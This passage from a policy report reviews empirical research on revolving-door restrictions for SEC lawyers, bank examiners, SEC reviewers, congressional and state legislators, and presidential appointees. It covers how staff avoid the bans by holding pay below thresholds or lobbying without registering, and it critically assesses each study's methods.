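The exemptions date from late 2003, when the SEC was moving to a new pay system with large raises that could have pushed many employees over the threshold. The agency argued that the ban made it hard to recruit talented people from industry, according to *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that wanted the exemptions to end.

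The exemptions mattered because many former staff go on to deal with the SEC for clients. More than 400 filed statements between 2001 and 2010 that they intended to represent someone before the agency, according to *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

POGO's *SEC Delays Revolving Door Restriction* recounts that the SEC's inspector general recommended closing the loophole almost three years before the agency did so. In June 2013, the SEC asked the Office of Government Ethics to end the exemptions. The change was due to take effect in January 2014 but was postponed to April to give the SEC time to educate its staff. POGO complained that the delay gave people three more months to leave without restrictions. The long notice also complicates research, because the lawyers who most wanted a law firm job could leave before the ban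 began.

### More cases from the lawyers the ban covered

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied SEC enforcement lawyers whose base pay was within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Only those above it came under the ban in 2014. The main outcome is whether a lawyer worked on at least one new civil enforcement case in a given year. A rise in cases among lawyers above the threshold would fit the capture hypothesis, and a fall would fit the schooling hypothesis.

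The results fit the capture hypothesis. Before 2014, lawyers above and below the threshold were about equally likely to bring a case. Afterwards, those above it became 35 percentage points more likely to do so, relative to those below it (95% confidence interval of about 13 to 57 points). This is a very large effect, since the average likelihood across the whole sample is about 33%.

The covered lawyers also did more of the demanding work. They became 32 percentage points more likely to lead a team, 35 points more likely to bring a fraud case and 31 points more likely to file a case that the defendant contested. Their rate of settled cases didn't clearly change, so they probably weren't just adding easy cases to their record. The main estimate compares lawyers in the same office and year, and simpler versions give similar results, from 28 to 38 points.

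However, the covered lawyers did not bring more cases than they had before. The rates below are rough reconstructions based on the simplest version of the regression, using the published coefficients, the average rate, and the share of lawyers on each side of the threshold.

| Lawyers who brought a case in a given year | 2010–2013 | 2014–2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold (ban applies from 2014) | 53% | 51% | −2 points |
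| Just below the threshold (no ban) | 58% | 18% | −40 points |

The difference between the two changes is 38 points, and nearly all of it comes from a sharp fall among lawyers the ban did not cover. The estimate is right only if something unrelated to the ban caused this fall and would have affected the covered lawyers equally. That is possible, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues don't identify such a cause. They suggest that lawyers below the threshold may have competed for a fixed supply of cases as their numbers grew, but the effect remains when they adjust for the number of competitors.

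### Why the two groups may not be comparable

Lawyers could choose which group to be in, and the share just below the threshold rose from 64% to 94% after the exemptions ended. Those who stayed above it probably cared least about a private job. If such people had always brought more cases, a gap between the groups would open even if nobody changed how they worked.

Sorting could account for much of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose the lawyers who would have been below the threshold anyway kept bringing cases at their old rate, and all the extra lawyers there brought none. The rate below the threshold would then fall from 58% to about 39%, not to the observed 18%.

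The ban may also have affected the comparison group. The researchers' model predicts that a lawyer who gives up a raise to protect a future job has more reason to please possible employers. Part of the gap could come from greater leniency below the threshold. In that case, the restriction might have reduced the SEC's total enforcement, because so few lawyers stayed above the threshold.

The key evidence comes from very few lawyers. Only about 6% of the lawyers near the threshold were above it after 2014, or roughly 50 annual records over four years, so a few unusually busy lawyers could change the result. The main comparison also averages the four years before the change and the four years after it, so it can't show whether the groups were already diverging before it.

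Another difficulty is that the regression adjusts for years of service but not for job grade. For most of the years in the payroll data, the top salary for one SEC grade, SK-14, was just below the threshold, so anyone above the threshold had to be in another grade, which might involve different work.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because the loss from a ban seems too small to more than double a lawyer's chance of bringing a case. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, a one-year ban costs an official about 3% of later private earnings, and repealing it would raise leniency at the SEC by only 0.7%. Leniency in the model isn't measured in cases, so the 0.7% can't be compared directly with the change in a lawyer's chance of bringing one.

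The study gives some support to the capture hypothesis, because the two groups diverged in the predicted direction when the ban began. But the study doesn't show how much of the divergence came from changes in behaviour, or that the SEC enforced the law more strictly overall.

### SEC lawyers who left for law firms

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2015). The paper traces the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% for other employers.

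The study uses three signs of tough enforcement: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. It doesn't count settlements as lenient, because 93% of the cases settled and settlements can be harsh or mild.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to lead to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An increase in a firm's specialisation in this work from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

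This is the opposite of what the capture hypothesis predicts, since these firms would seem to gain most from a lenient SEC. But a law firm that defends companies may want someone who knows how to build a strong case against them. Peter Bresnan, for example, left as a deputy director of enforcement in December 2007 to join the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. In November 2009 he told the SEC that a client had retained him in connection with the SEC's case against Bank of America. Almost two years had passed, so a one-year ban would not have affected this work.

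There were some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, where they had better access to senior officials. It was also weaker when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. These are the lawyers firms might value most for their contacts, so the pattern fits Che's argument that the revolving door's effect depends on what firms are paying for. But deHaan and colleagues tested for leniency in six ways, each with several outcomes, so a few positive results could easily arise by chance.

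The most able lawyers may be tougher and also more likely to get good jobs. DeHaan and colleagues accounted for law school, experience and the predicted chance of leaving, and their results did not change. They also argue that if ability were the whole explanation, all the lawyers who left for good jobs should look tough, not only those who joined SEC specialists. This argument is only partly convincing, because specialist firms may be better than others at recognising a good SEC lawyer.

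The study also covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring, so it would miss favours done before that decision. As an indirect check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found no difference in how lawyers handled them. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about obscure cases, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

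Both SEC studies assume that individual lawyers can influence a case. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura offer some evidence for this in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*. They found that financial penalties were higher, and dismissals less common, when the enforcement lawyer's politics differed from the defendant's.

### Prosecutors who left for private practice

Federal prosecutors do similar work to SEC enforcement lawyers and often move to the same kinds of law firm, yet Miller and Curry found that prosecutors who left for private practice were more lenient toward companies. This was mainly because they more often used agreements not to prosecute in place of guilty pleas.

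Leniency in fines was concentrated in cases where a large law firm defended the company. In those cases, the average fine was about $49,000 if the prosecutor later went into private practice and $147,000 if not. Miller and Curry found no similar gap for banks or publicly traded companies as such, so the presence of a possible employer seems to matter more than the defendant's wealth. They suggest that lowering a fine may be a safer way to do a favour than dropping charges, because it attracts less attention from supervisors and the press.

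The evidence on fines is less consistent than the evidence on case outcomes. Without adjustments for the type of case and defendant, the two groups of prosecutors imposed similar fines overall. Prosecutors bound for private practice also seemed more likely to give lenient outcomes when a large firm was on the other side, but that additional effect was not statistically significant.

Miller and Curry's most careful comparison uses the 6% of cases in which companies under the same docket number received different outcomes, so the underlying facts are nearly the same. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were still 6 percentage points more likely to be lenient, and their fines were about $10,750 lower. The comparison can't rule out that these prosecutors had always been more lenient.

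### How these findings can all be true

DeHaan and colleagues compare people who left with people who stayed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues study what happens when an outside job becomes less valuable. Suppose an average SEC lawyer wins $10 million in damages per case. A very able lawyer could win $13 million but accepts $12 million because she hopes to join a law firm. If she leaves, she will look $2 million tougher than the lawyers who stayed. But the hope of a job reduced the damages by $1 million, and a restriction that removed this hope would raise them.

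A lawyer can also be strict at one stage of a case and lenient at another. DeHaan and colleagues measure how tough lawyers are after the SEC has filed charges, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measure whether a lawyer brings a case. A lawyer who wants a reputation for skill might put great effort into a few prominent cases and not pursue others.

The type of defendant may also explain some of the disagreement. Charging a chief executive brings publicity and can advance a lawyer's career, but Miller and Curry study only cases against companies, which law firms want to keep as clients. The same ambitious lawyer could be harsh on an executive and generous to the company. This wouldn't explain all of the disagreement, since deHaan and colleagues also found higher damages.

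An official who is tough on average can still favour particular firms. US patent examiners who later left were lenient toward their future employers, and Miller and Curry's results on fines also depend on who was on the other side. DeHaan and colleagues came closest to testing for such favours when they looked at law firms that had worked on a case alongside the lawyer's future employer, and they found no consistent leniency. Even so, an agency that looked only at its lawyers' overall records could miss favours in a few cases.

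Among technology regulators, the closest match to an SEC lawyer is probably a competition or privacy lawyer at the FTC. The SEC evidence gives no strong reason to expect these lawyers to be lenient on average, but it does suggest watching decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as dropped investigations.

### The employment ban on bank examiners

Bank examiners inspect a bank's loans, finances and controls, and give it a confidential rating. At a large bank, one examiner may lead this work for years and deal constantly with the bank's managers. That examiner knows which company might offer them a job, so they have more opportunity than most regulators to trade leniency for one.

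US Senate investigators reported in 2004 that Riggs Bank in Washington had hired the federal examiner who led its supervision. Congress responded with an employment ban in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The ban took effect in December 2005 and covers people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. For a year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank or from a company that controls it.

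| Job in the first year after leaving | Allowed for the bank's former senior examiner? |
|---|---|
| Employee, officer or director of the bank | No |
| Consultant who works directly for the bank | No |
| Employee of a consultancy that advises the bank, but working only for other clients | Yes |
| Employee of a rival bank | Yes |

An examiner who breaks the rule can be fined, ordered to leave the bank, and banned from the banking industry for up to five years. The agency can waive the rule in individual cases.

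This ban is stricter than the representation ban on senior SEC staff but much narrower, since it covers only the lead examiner and only one banking group. Other team members can join the bank immediately if they did not have equivalent responsibility. The lead examiner can join a rival bank, which allows the kind of exchange that De Chiara and Schwarz warn about, in which firms take turns hiring one another's regulators.

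No known study has measured whether the ban made examiners stricter. A simple before-and-after comparison would be unreliable, because the financial crisis began less than two years after the ban took effect and changed both bank supervision and the job market. The ratings are also confidential, so most outside researchers can't see whether an examiner treated a bank leniently. Researchers with access to these records could run a better test by comparing lead examiners with senior colleagues on the same teams whom the ban did not cover, before and after December 2005. The Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more examiners in 2016, which offers another possible comparison.

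### When bank examiners leave

There is no test of the ban, so the best-known evidence is about the timing of job moves. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to follow the careers of federal and state banking regulators, and found that more of them left for private jobs when the economy was strong. They also compared job moves with enforcement actions across states. Moves in both directions rose when enforcement was intense, but moves into regulation rose more than moves out.

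Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators leave for industry when enforcement is strict. They think this counts against the idea that banks reward leniency with jobs, which might lead to more departures when enforcement is weak. The pattern fits the schooling hypothesis better, because skill in applying the rules is most valuable to banks when regulators are enforcing them strictly.

This evidence is indirect. A surge of enforcement creates work for anyone who understands the rules, so banks might hire more former regulators regardless of how strict each one had been. Statewide totals don't show whether the examiners who left were the toughest or the most lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues, in an early draft, cite the study as evidence that lenient banking regulators struggle to find private jobs, but the totals aren't enough to establish that.

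Lucca and colleagues are more worried about keeping good staff. PBS reported that the most educated regulators in their research stayed the shortest time. A wider employment ban might persuade some experienced examiners to stay, but might also deter able recruits.

Firms' behavior after hiring former regulators also gives some support to the idea that they pay for skill. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms' hiring of executives from agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, the firms became less risky and did more to manage risk, especially if the new executive came from an agency that monitors banks' safety. Firms planning to become more cautious may have looked for such people, so the executives did not necessarily cause the change. Still, the drop in risk is hard to reconcile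 with the idea that banks hire former regulators mainly to get away with taking more risk.

The same study found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry when the firm announced such a hire. This shows that investors expected the firm to benefit, possibly because the former regulator could win it favours.

### SEC reviewers and their former audit firms

All these restrictions concern what officials do after they leave. But the SEC also hires many accountants from the industry it oversees, and the evidence that this causes problems is clearer. The accountants work in the division that reviews companies' financial statements, and many used to work for one of the "Big Four" audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A reviewer who came from Deloitte may later check the accounts of a company that Deloitte audits, and an error would reflect badly on the reviewer's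 old firm.

Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, point out that agencies often keep new recruits away from decisions about their former employers for a time, but that there is little evidence about such rules. They compiled 14 years of employment records for more than 250 SEC accountants. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* gives the main figures:

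| Review team | How often it flagged errors |
|---|---|
| No reviewer from the company's audit firm | 32% |
| At least one reviewer from the company's audit firm | 16–19%, depending on team size |

Teams with a connected reviewer were about half as likely to flag errors as teams without one. They also asked fewer questions, wrote lower-quality comments and put less pressure on companies to correct their filings. The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade.

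The SEC seems to have an informal cooling-off period, although the researchers found no written policy. In their first year, reviewers had only a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their old firm audited. In their second year the chance rose to 25%, roughly what random assignment would produce if each of the Big Four audited a quarter of the companies under review. So the SEC appears to stop separating reviewers from their old firm's clients while the bias is still near its strongest.

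Toynbee thinks the bias is probably unconscious. Reviewers may trust methods they once used, or find it hard to believe that former colleagues made a mistake. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules may miss this bias because they mostly cover direct ties and last only one or two years, as the McCombs School of Business notes. The reviewer in this example never worked for the company under review, only for its auditor.

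DeHaan and colleagues found no such bias among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms. But their data on this point covered only 195 lawyer-case pairings, and they compared these lawyers' overall results with those of other SEC lawyers, without looking specifically at cases involving a lawyer's former firm. An overall comparison could miss this kind of bias, because reviewers like those Kubic and colleagues studied could be as strict as their peers with other companies and still go easy on clients of their old firm.

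Kubic suggests that a cooling-off period of more than one year could improve reviews. This need not mean hiring fewer people from industry. About 76% of the reviewers had ties to a Big Four firm, so if a quarter of their assignments involved that firm's clients, the SEC would have to reassign at most about a fifth of all assignments. It could often swap them, so that a former Deloitte accountant reviews a KPMG client and a former KPMG accountant reviews a Deloitte client. Toynbee warns that limited staff could make a fixed cut-off difficult. Swaps would be hardest in specialised industries where few reviewers understand the accounts.

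A technology regulator that recruits from several companies could use the same approach. An engineer from one cloud provider could inspect another provider's systems while their knowledge is still fresh. This would be much harder in a field with only two or three large employers, because the regulator might have nobody else qualified to inspect the engineer's former company. The engineer might also be biased against a former rival, a bias that Kubic and colleagues' comparison was not designed to detect.

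## Lobbying bans on legislators and their staff

Displacement is easiest to measure for bans on lobbying by former legislators and their staff, although legislators are not regulators. US lobbyists generally have to register, so researchers can match the registers with lists of former legislators and staff to see who became a lobbyist and when.

The bans reduce the number of former legislators and staff who register as lobbyists in the first year or two after leaving, but it's less clear that they reduce industry influence. Some staff keep their pay below the level that triggers the ban, firms hire people it doesn't cover, and some former officials join lobbying firms without registering. State bans may also discourage people from running for office.

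### The 2007 reform

Congress passed the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act in 2007, after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribery. Lawmakers had agreed to extend the one-year lobbying ban on former members to two years for senators, but a revolt in the House nearly defeated the bill, according to Public Citizen's *The Atlantic Talks to Craig Holman About The Revolving Door*. The ban for former House members stayed at one year.

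| Former job | Whom they may not contact for a client | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | Anyone in Congress | Two years |
| House member | Anyone in Congress | One year |
| Senate staff paid at least 75% of a senator's salary | Anyone in the Senate | One year |
| House staff paid at least 75% of a member's salary | The offices they recently worked for | One year |

Members' pay has been $174,000 since 2009, so the usual staff threshold is $130,500. The House Ethics Committee (2024) still gives this figure and applies the ban to House staff who were paid at that rate for at least two of their last 12 months.

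The staff ban had existed since 1991 with the same 75% threshold, but Wirsching's *Supporting Information for Sorting for K Street* explains that the reform made it much easier to enforce. Covered staff must now report job negotiations, and Congress publishes their names and the dates of their bans. The reform also extended the ban on Senate staff, which had covered only their former office, to the whole Senate.

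These are all representation bans. Roll Call's *Time for Congress to Slow the Revolving Door* (2007) pointed out that a former member could still plan and supervise a lobbying campaign while a colleague phoned Congress. The Senate's version of the bill would have barred former members from such work for two years, but the final law left out that provision. Even so, Senator Trent Lott announced that he would leave by the end of 2007, "presumably to avoid" the new rules, according to Roll Call's *The Lobbyist Cometh* (2007).

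### Fewer registrations by former congressional staff

In *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door*, Drutman and Cain (2013) tested the reform with payroll and lobbying records from 2001 to 2011. They compared staff above the 75% threshold with "high-level" staff who earned 60–75% of a member's salary and were free to lobby. After the reform, the share who became lobbyists within a year of leaving fell more among the covered staff.

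The fall was much larger in the Senate, where the ban covers the whole chamber, than in the House. It was largest among Senate committee staff. This is good evidence that the rules mattered, since the Abramoff scandal and the 2008 recession would have affected both chambers.

Much of the effect may have been to delay lobbying. The abstract of another draft, posted on the Election Law Blog, reports a measurable effect on registration in the first year but "a much smaller effect on the probability of lobbying eventually".

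Drutman and Cain also found displacement. Demand rose for high-level Senate committee staff below the threshold, and for House committee staff above it, who could still contact most of the House. This complicates the main result because these Senate staff are part of the comparison group. In a hypothetical example, 100 covered and 100 uncovered staff leave Congress each year, and lobbying firms respond to the ban by hiring three uncovered staff in place of three covered ones.

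| | Covered staff who become lobbyists | Uncovered staff who become lobbyists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After the reform | 7 | 13 | 20 |

If a ban made covered staff 3 percentage points less likely to become lobbyists, and an equal number of uncovered staff 3 points more likely, the total number of new lobbyists would not change. A difference-in-differences estimate would still be a fall of 6 points, twice the real fall among covered staff. The real shift is probably less extreme, but the estimate can't be read as a fall in the total number of lobbyists from Congress.

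### Staff who stay below the threshold

The same problem arises if staff move themselves into the comparison group. Officials in some federal agencies hold down their pay to avoid the section 207 ban, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff do too. Congressional offices have few rules about pay, and the most senior aides often set salaries. One former aide described a colleague who turned down a raise, saying, "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."

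Wirsching studied 59,471 full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016. Before the reform, salaries showed no unusual gap at the threshold. Afterwards, about 18% more staff earned just below it than just above it. The bunching was stronger in the Senate, where the ban is broader, and among committee staff, whose contacts are worth more to lobbying firms. Some false thresholds also produced statistically significant jumps, but the jump at the real one was by far the largest.

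The threshold had existed since 1991, but staff seem to have started avoiding the ban only when Congress began to enforce and publicise it. Better enforcement can therefore increase avoidance as well as compliance, at least where people can easily control whether a rule covers them.

Avoiding the ban also seems to have helped staff find lobbying jobs. After the reform, 796 staff moved from above the threshold to below it. They were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying around that time, while the average for all staff was 1.5% a year. More than 90% of these moves did not involve a demotion, so most of these staff seem to have kept a job of similar rank for less money.

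Wirsching can't be sure the pay cuts were deliberate. Staff who are about to leave might earn less in their last months for other reasons, although pay cuts that did not cross the threshold had no similar effect. The payroll data also misclassify some people. Wirsching's measure of who was covered in their final year matches Congress's published list for 79% of the staff who appear on it.

These moves are too rare to explain much of the fall that Drutman and Cain found. An extra 2 to 3 percentage points among 796 people is only 16 to 24 more lobbyists over nine years. Staff who declined raises and never crossed the threshold could matter more, but Wirsching could not identify them individually because nobody records declined raises.

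### Bans on state legislators

Forty US states have adopted revolving-door laws for their legislators, most with a one-year ban on lobbying. Fisman and colleagues matched legislators' names with state lobbying registers and election results. For their main estimates, they compared 18 states that adopted laws from 1998 onwards with states that adopted them later or not at all. The table shows their results from January 2026.

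| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Former legislator registers as a lobbyist within one year | 6.1% | −3.9 points |
| Registers within two years | 9.4% | −5.4 points |
| Registers over a longer period | 14.2% | −2.2 points (imprecise) |
| New candidates per district election | 0.92 | −0.14 |
| Incumbent seeks re-election | 78% | +3.7 points |
| Incumbent wins | 73% | +4.4 points |
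| Only one candidate stands | 31% | +9.4 points |

The first-year fall is large, at 64% of the average. But the longer-run estimate is less than half the size of the two-year estimate, which suggests that many former legislators register as lobbyists later, though the longer-run estimate is too imprecise to show how many.

Part of the fall in lobbying may also reflect a change in who leaves office. If a law persuades would-be lobbyists to stay in the legislature, fewer of those who leave will want to lobby. Most states' registers in the data begin in 2006, so laws passed before then can add little to the estimates for lobbying.

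Strickland (2020), in *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists*, found a smaller effect. He searched the lobbying registers for 1989 and 2011 for people who had served in state legislatures over roughly the previous two decades. Each extra year of waiting was associated with about three fewer former legislators on a state's register, or roughly 15%. The two results are compatible because Strickland's count includes many people who had left office long before, and a one-year delay would hardly affect someone who left ten years earlier.

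Strickland thinks legislative turnover matters more than the length of the ban. A former legislator's contacts are useful only while old colleagues remain in office, so clients have less reason to hire former members of a legislature with high turnover. He found that states with more former legislators had more of them working as lobbyists, but only up to a point. A one-year ban may therefore have more effect in a legislature that loses many members at the next election than in one where almost everyone returns.

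### Who stops running for office

Fisman and colleagues explain the election results with a model of a career divided into three equal periods. A candidate can stay in private work throughout, or serve in office first and then become a lobbyist. Under a ban, they must spend the period after leaving office in ordinary private work.

The example below applies the model to the paper's rough annual pay figures of $45,000 for a legislator, $125,000 for private work and $200,000 for a lobbyist. It treats each period as one year and assumes that the person cares only about money.

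| Career | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never holds office | $125,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| Office, then lobbying, with no ban | $45,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $445,000 |
| Office, then a ban, then lobbying | $45,000 | $125,000 | $200,000 | $370,000 |

The ban makes this person slightly better off staying out of politics. Someone who values holding office at more than $80,000 a year, on top of the salary, would run with or without the ban. Fisman and colleagues expect people with strong political convictions to value office most, so the ban should mainly deter moderates.

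The data fit this prediction. The number of new candidates fell by about 15% overall, but by 46% among independents and 37% among moderates. Politicians who later became lobbyists were also more moderate than those who didn't. Fisman and colleagues infer that bans may make the pool of candidates more polarised. The effect on legislatures is less clear, because moderates already in office became less likely to leave. The study found no clear evidence that the laws deterred better-educated candidates.

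The model probably overstates the burden of a typical ban, which lasts one year, while a legislator's term usually lasts two or four. The fall in candidates is also surprisingly large. Among people who ran after 1998, only about 12% of legislators and 7% of unsuccessful candidates ever appear as lobbyists in the data, so even a ban that deterred every future lobbyist would be unlikely to reduce new candidates by 15%. Fisman and colleagues reply that many more people may expect to become lobbyists than actually do, and that their matching misses some lobbyists. Both explanations are plausible, but other changes could also have contributed to the fall. About half of these laws were part of wider ethics reforms, although the effects were similar in states that passed a ban on its own.

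The results for incumbents are the least robust. When Fisman and colleagues account for term limits, which force legislators out after a set number of years, the effect on whether incumbents run again shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The effect on new candidates remains significant in that test but weakens when they add controls for pay and campaign finance rules. The rise in uncontested elections persists across these tests.

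Appointed regulators don't face elections, so these results carry over to them only in part. A ban could discourage people from applying to a technology regulator, but the agency can choose among those who do apply. The agency could also raise salaries, which might offset some of the loss of applicants.

### Lobbying without registering

A fall in registrations would mean little if former officials did the same work without registering. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, people must register only if a client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on that client. An adviser who spends eight of 50 hours for a client on lobbying, or 16%, does not have to register. Time spent preparing for a contact counts toward the 20%, but lobbyists report their own hours and nobody routinely checks for people who should have registered.

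The ban on contact applies whether or not a former Senate aide registers as a lobbyist. An aide covered by the ban can't call the Senate for a client even once, but can legally give a lobbying firm "strategic advice" from the first day after leaving. A former aide whose pay was below the ban's threshold can make those calls, and may not need to register if they make few of them.

The best-known example is Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate who joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. His case was not unusual. Sunlight Foundation's *All cooled off* (2015) describes four former senators who held similar jobs without registering, one of them at a law firm whose clients included Microsoft.

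d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, tried to detect unregistered lobbying from its effect on firms' revenue. They used career records to find former members and staff who had joined lobbying firms without registering, and identified 43 at the 129 largest firms between 1998 and 2012. They then tested whether a firm's lobbying revenue changed when one of these people arrived or left.

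Lobbying firms' revenue was 10–20% higher while they employed an unregistered person who had worked in Congress, an effect about as large as that of a typical registered lobbyist. Unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress had no similar effect, so the increase probably didn't come just from having more staff. If the former congressional employees really spent less than 20% of their time on lobbying, they must have been extraordinarily productive. D'Este and colleagues suggest that some may instead have been breaking the rule that requires people who lobby more than that to register.

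Alternatively, a famous former senator could attract clients by reputation alone and leave the lobbying to registered colleagues. The firm would earn more without anyone breaking the law, so the revenue figures can't show how many people should have registered.

D'Este and colleagues value these people's contribution at $149 million, or about 1.8% of the large firms' lobbying revenue. This understates total unregistered lobbying because it leaves out companies' own lobbyists, think tanks and consultancies that don't register at all.

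The political scientist Tim LaPira produced a much higher estimate. He and Herschel Thomas randomly sampled people from a commercial directory of lobbyists, and students searched online for their past and current jobs. About half of those doing paid policy work had not reported any lobbying, LaPira writes in *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (Sunlight Foundation, 2013). In *The lobbying economy is twice as big as we think* (James Madison University, 2014), he puts total spending in 2012 at "probably $7 billion", compared with the $3.3 billion that lobbyists reported.

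This figure overestimates how much lobbying people hide to avoid a ban. It includes anyone in the private sector whose job is to influence policy, such as people who write reports or run publicity campaigns, and many of them never worked in government. Also, half the people would account for half the money only if unregistered advocates cost about as much as registered lobbyists. The amount that matters for judging a ban probably lies between the two estimates.

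It is also uncertain how much unregistered lobbying the 2007 reform caused. D'Este and colleagues found very few unregistered former officials at large firms before 2005 and rapid growth from 2007. But the Obama administration restricted the hiring of recent lobbyists in 2009, which gave people another reason not to register, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two policies. The Center for Responsive Politics found that more than 46% of the lobbyists who were active in 2011 but reported no activity in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016) treats this as a sign that many had changed their work just enough to avoid reporting it, though some may have moved to other duties.

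Strickland found that when states broadened their definition of a lobbyist, more former legislators registered. Some of them had probably been doing similar work before without being required to.

Former members of Congress and their staff can also lobby agencies such as the FCC or the FTC immediately, because the general bans cover only contact with Congress. This may be especially useful to technology companies, because agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and may want to stay on good terms with people close to its members. No known study measures how many former members or staff switch to lobbying agencies because of a ban.

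Current proposals would close only some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Close the Revolving Door Act of 2025* (2025) would ban former members of Congress from lobbying for life. The ban covers communications and appearances intended to influence, so it would still distinguish between making a lobbying call and only planning one. *Closing Washington's Revolving Door* (Nunn, 2026) proposes cutting the pensions of former members who become lobbyists. If officials used the lobbying register to decide whose pension to cut, former members would have another reason not to register.

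### What a fall in registrations says about influence

A fall in lobbying registrations is good evidence that a ban changes careers, at least for a while. Former officials may have stopped trying to influence their old colleagues, waited a year before lobbying them, or done similar work under another title. Registration data can't distinguish those who stopped from those who did similar work under another title.

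Lobbying revenue gives some evidence that the federal ban restricts valuable contact with Congress. Wirsching compared staff who had moved below the pay threshold for the ban in their last year in Congress with staff who stayed above it. In the year they left, those who had avoided the ban brought in an estimated $215,000 in lobbying revenue, compared with $98,000 for those subject to it. The gap was similar a year later and close to zero after that, when both groups could contact Congress freely.

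The timing is consistent with clients paying for access to former colleagues. But differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap, and the later drop is statistically significant in only some of the tests. The figures also exclude lobbyists who work directly for a company.

But the ban may reduce a covered aide's revenue without reducing the client's influence. The client can instead pay one of the aide's former colleagues who earned slightly too little to be covered. That colleague may know the same people in the Senate. The ban reduces the client's influence only if the replacement is less persuasive, or if the added cost and trouble lead the client to lobby less.

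Lobbying registers also don't record what people do before they leave government. In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2020) found that members of Congress who employed future lobbyists were more productive legislators, especially in those aides' last terms. These members sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the topics that lobbying clients most often raise, and gave lobbying firms more access. The higher productivity fits the schooling hypothesis, while the extra access is closer to what the capture hypothesis predicts. A count of registrations would not show whether a ban had weakened either effect.

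None of these studies tests whether the bans changed the laws legislators passed. Researchers could compare the share of bills backed by former staffers' clients that passed before and after a ban, but they would also need to know about the unregistered advisers. A technology regulator could collect better information about its own former staff by asking companies to name everyone who helped prepare a submission, including people who never contacted the agency. It could then see whether a ban on contact had reduced former staff's involvement or only kept them out of meetings.

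## Presidential ethics pledges and the move of US officials to AI companies

Section 207's one-year ban on contacting a former agency is the legal minimum for senior US officials. Since 1993, four presidents have also required their political appointees to sign stricter ethics pledges, some with bans of five years or more. But a president can easily cancel a pledge, and both Clinton and Trump released their appointees as they left office. No pledge appears to be in force in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies employ many former officials. Section 207 allows them to do most of what their new employers need. No known study links their moves to any policy decision.

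### What the pledges required

In 1977, Jimmy Carter probably asked some appointees to avoid, for two years, jobs that would let them profit from their government service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). Researchers found no signed copies of such a pledge in his presidential library.

The four later pledges let appointees take industry jobs but restricted lobbying. George W. Bush did not require a pledge and told agency heads to make sure staff followed the existing rules.

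| Pledge | Main limits after leaving | Behind-the-scenes help for US clients | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1993 | No lobbying the former agency for five years, and no work as an agent of a foreign government, ever | Allowed | Clinton revoked it from January 20, 2001 |
| Obama, 2009 | No contact with the former agency for two years, and no lobbying senior officials while the administration lasted | Allowed | Trump revoked it in January 2017 |
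| Trump, 2017 | No lobbying the former agency for five years, and no work as an agent of a foreign government, ever | Restricted, with large exceptions | Trump revoked it from January 20, 2021 |
| Biden, 2021 | No contact with the former agency for two years, and no lobbying senior officials for two years or until the administration ended, whichever was later | Senior appointees could not help with forbidden contacts for a year | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |

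Clinton's pledge was strictest about foreign clients. Under the White House's *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Appointees* (1993), anyone who had taken part in a trade negotiation promised that for five years they would not "represent, aid or advise" a foreign government or company if the aim was to influence a US agency. For US clients, the pledge covered only direct contact.

Only political appointees signed these pledges. Career staff, such as patent examiners and bank examiners, never came under them.

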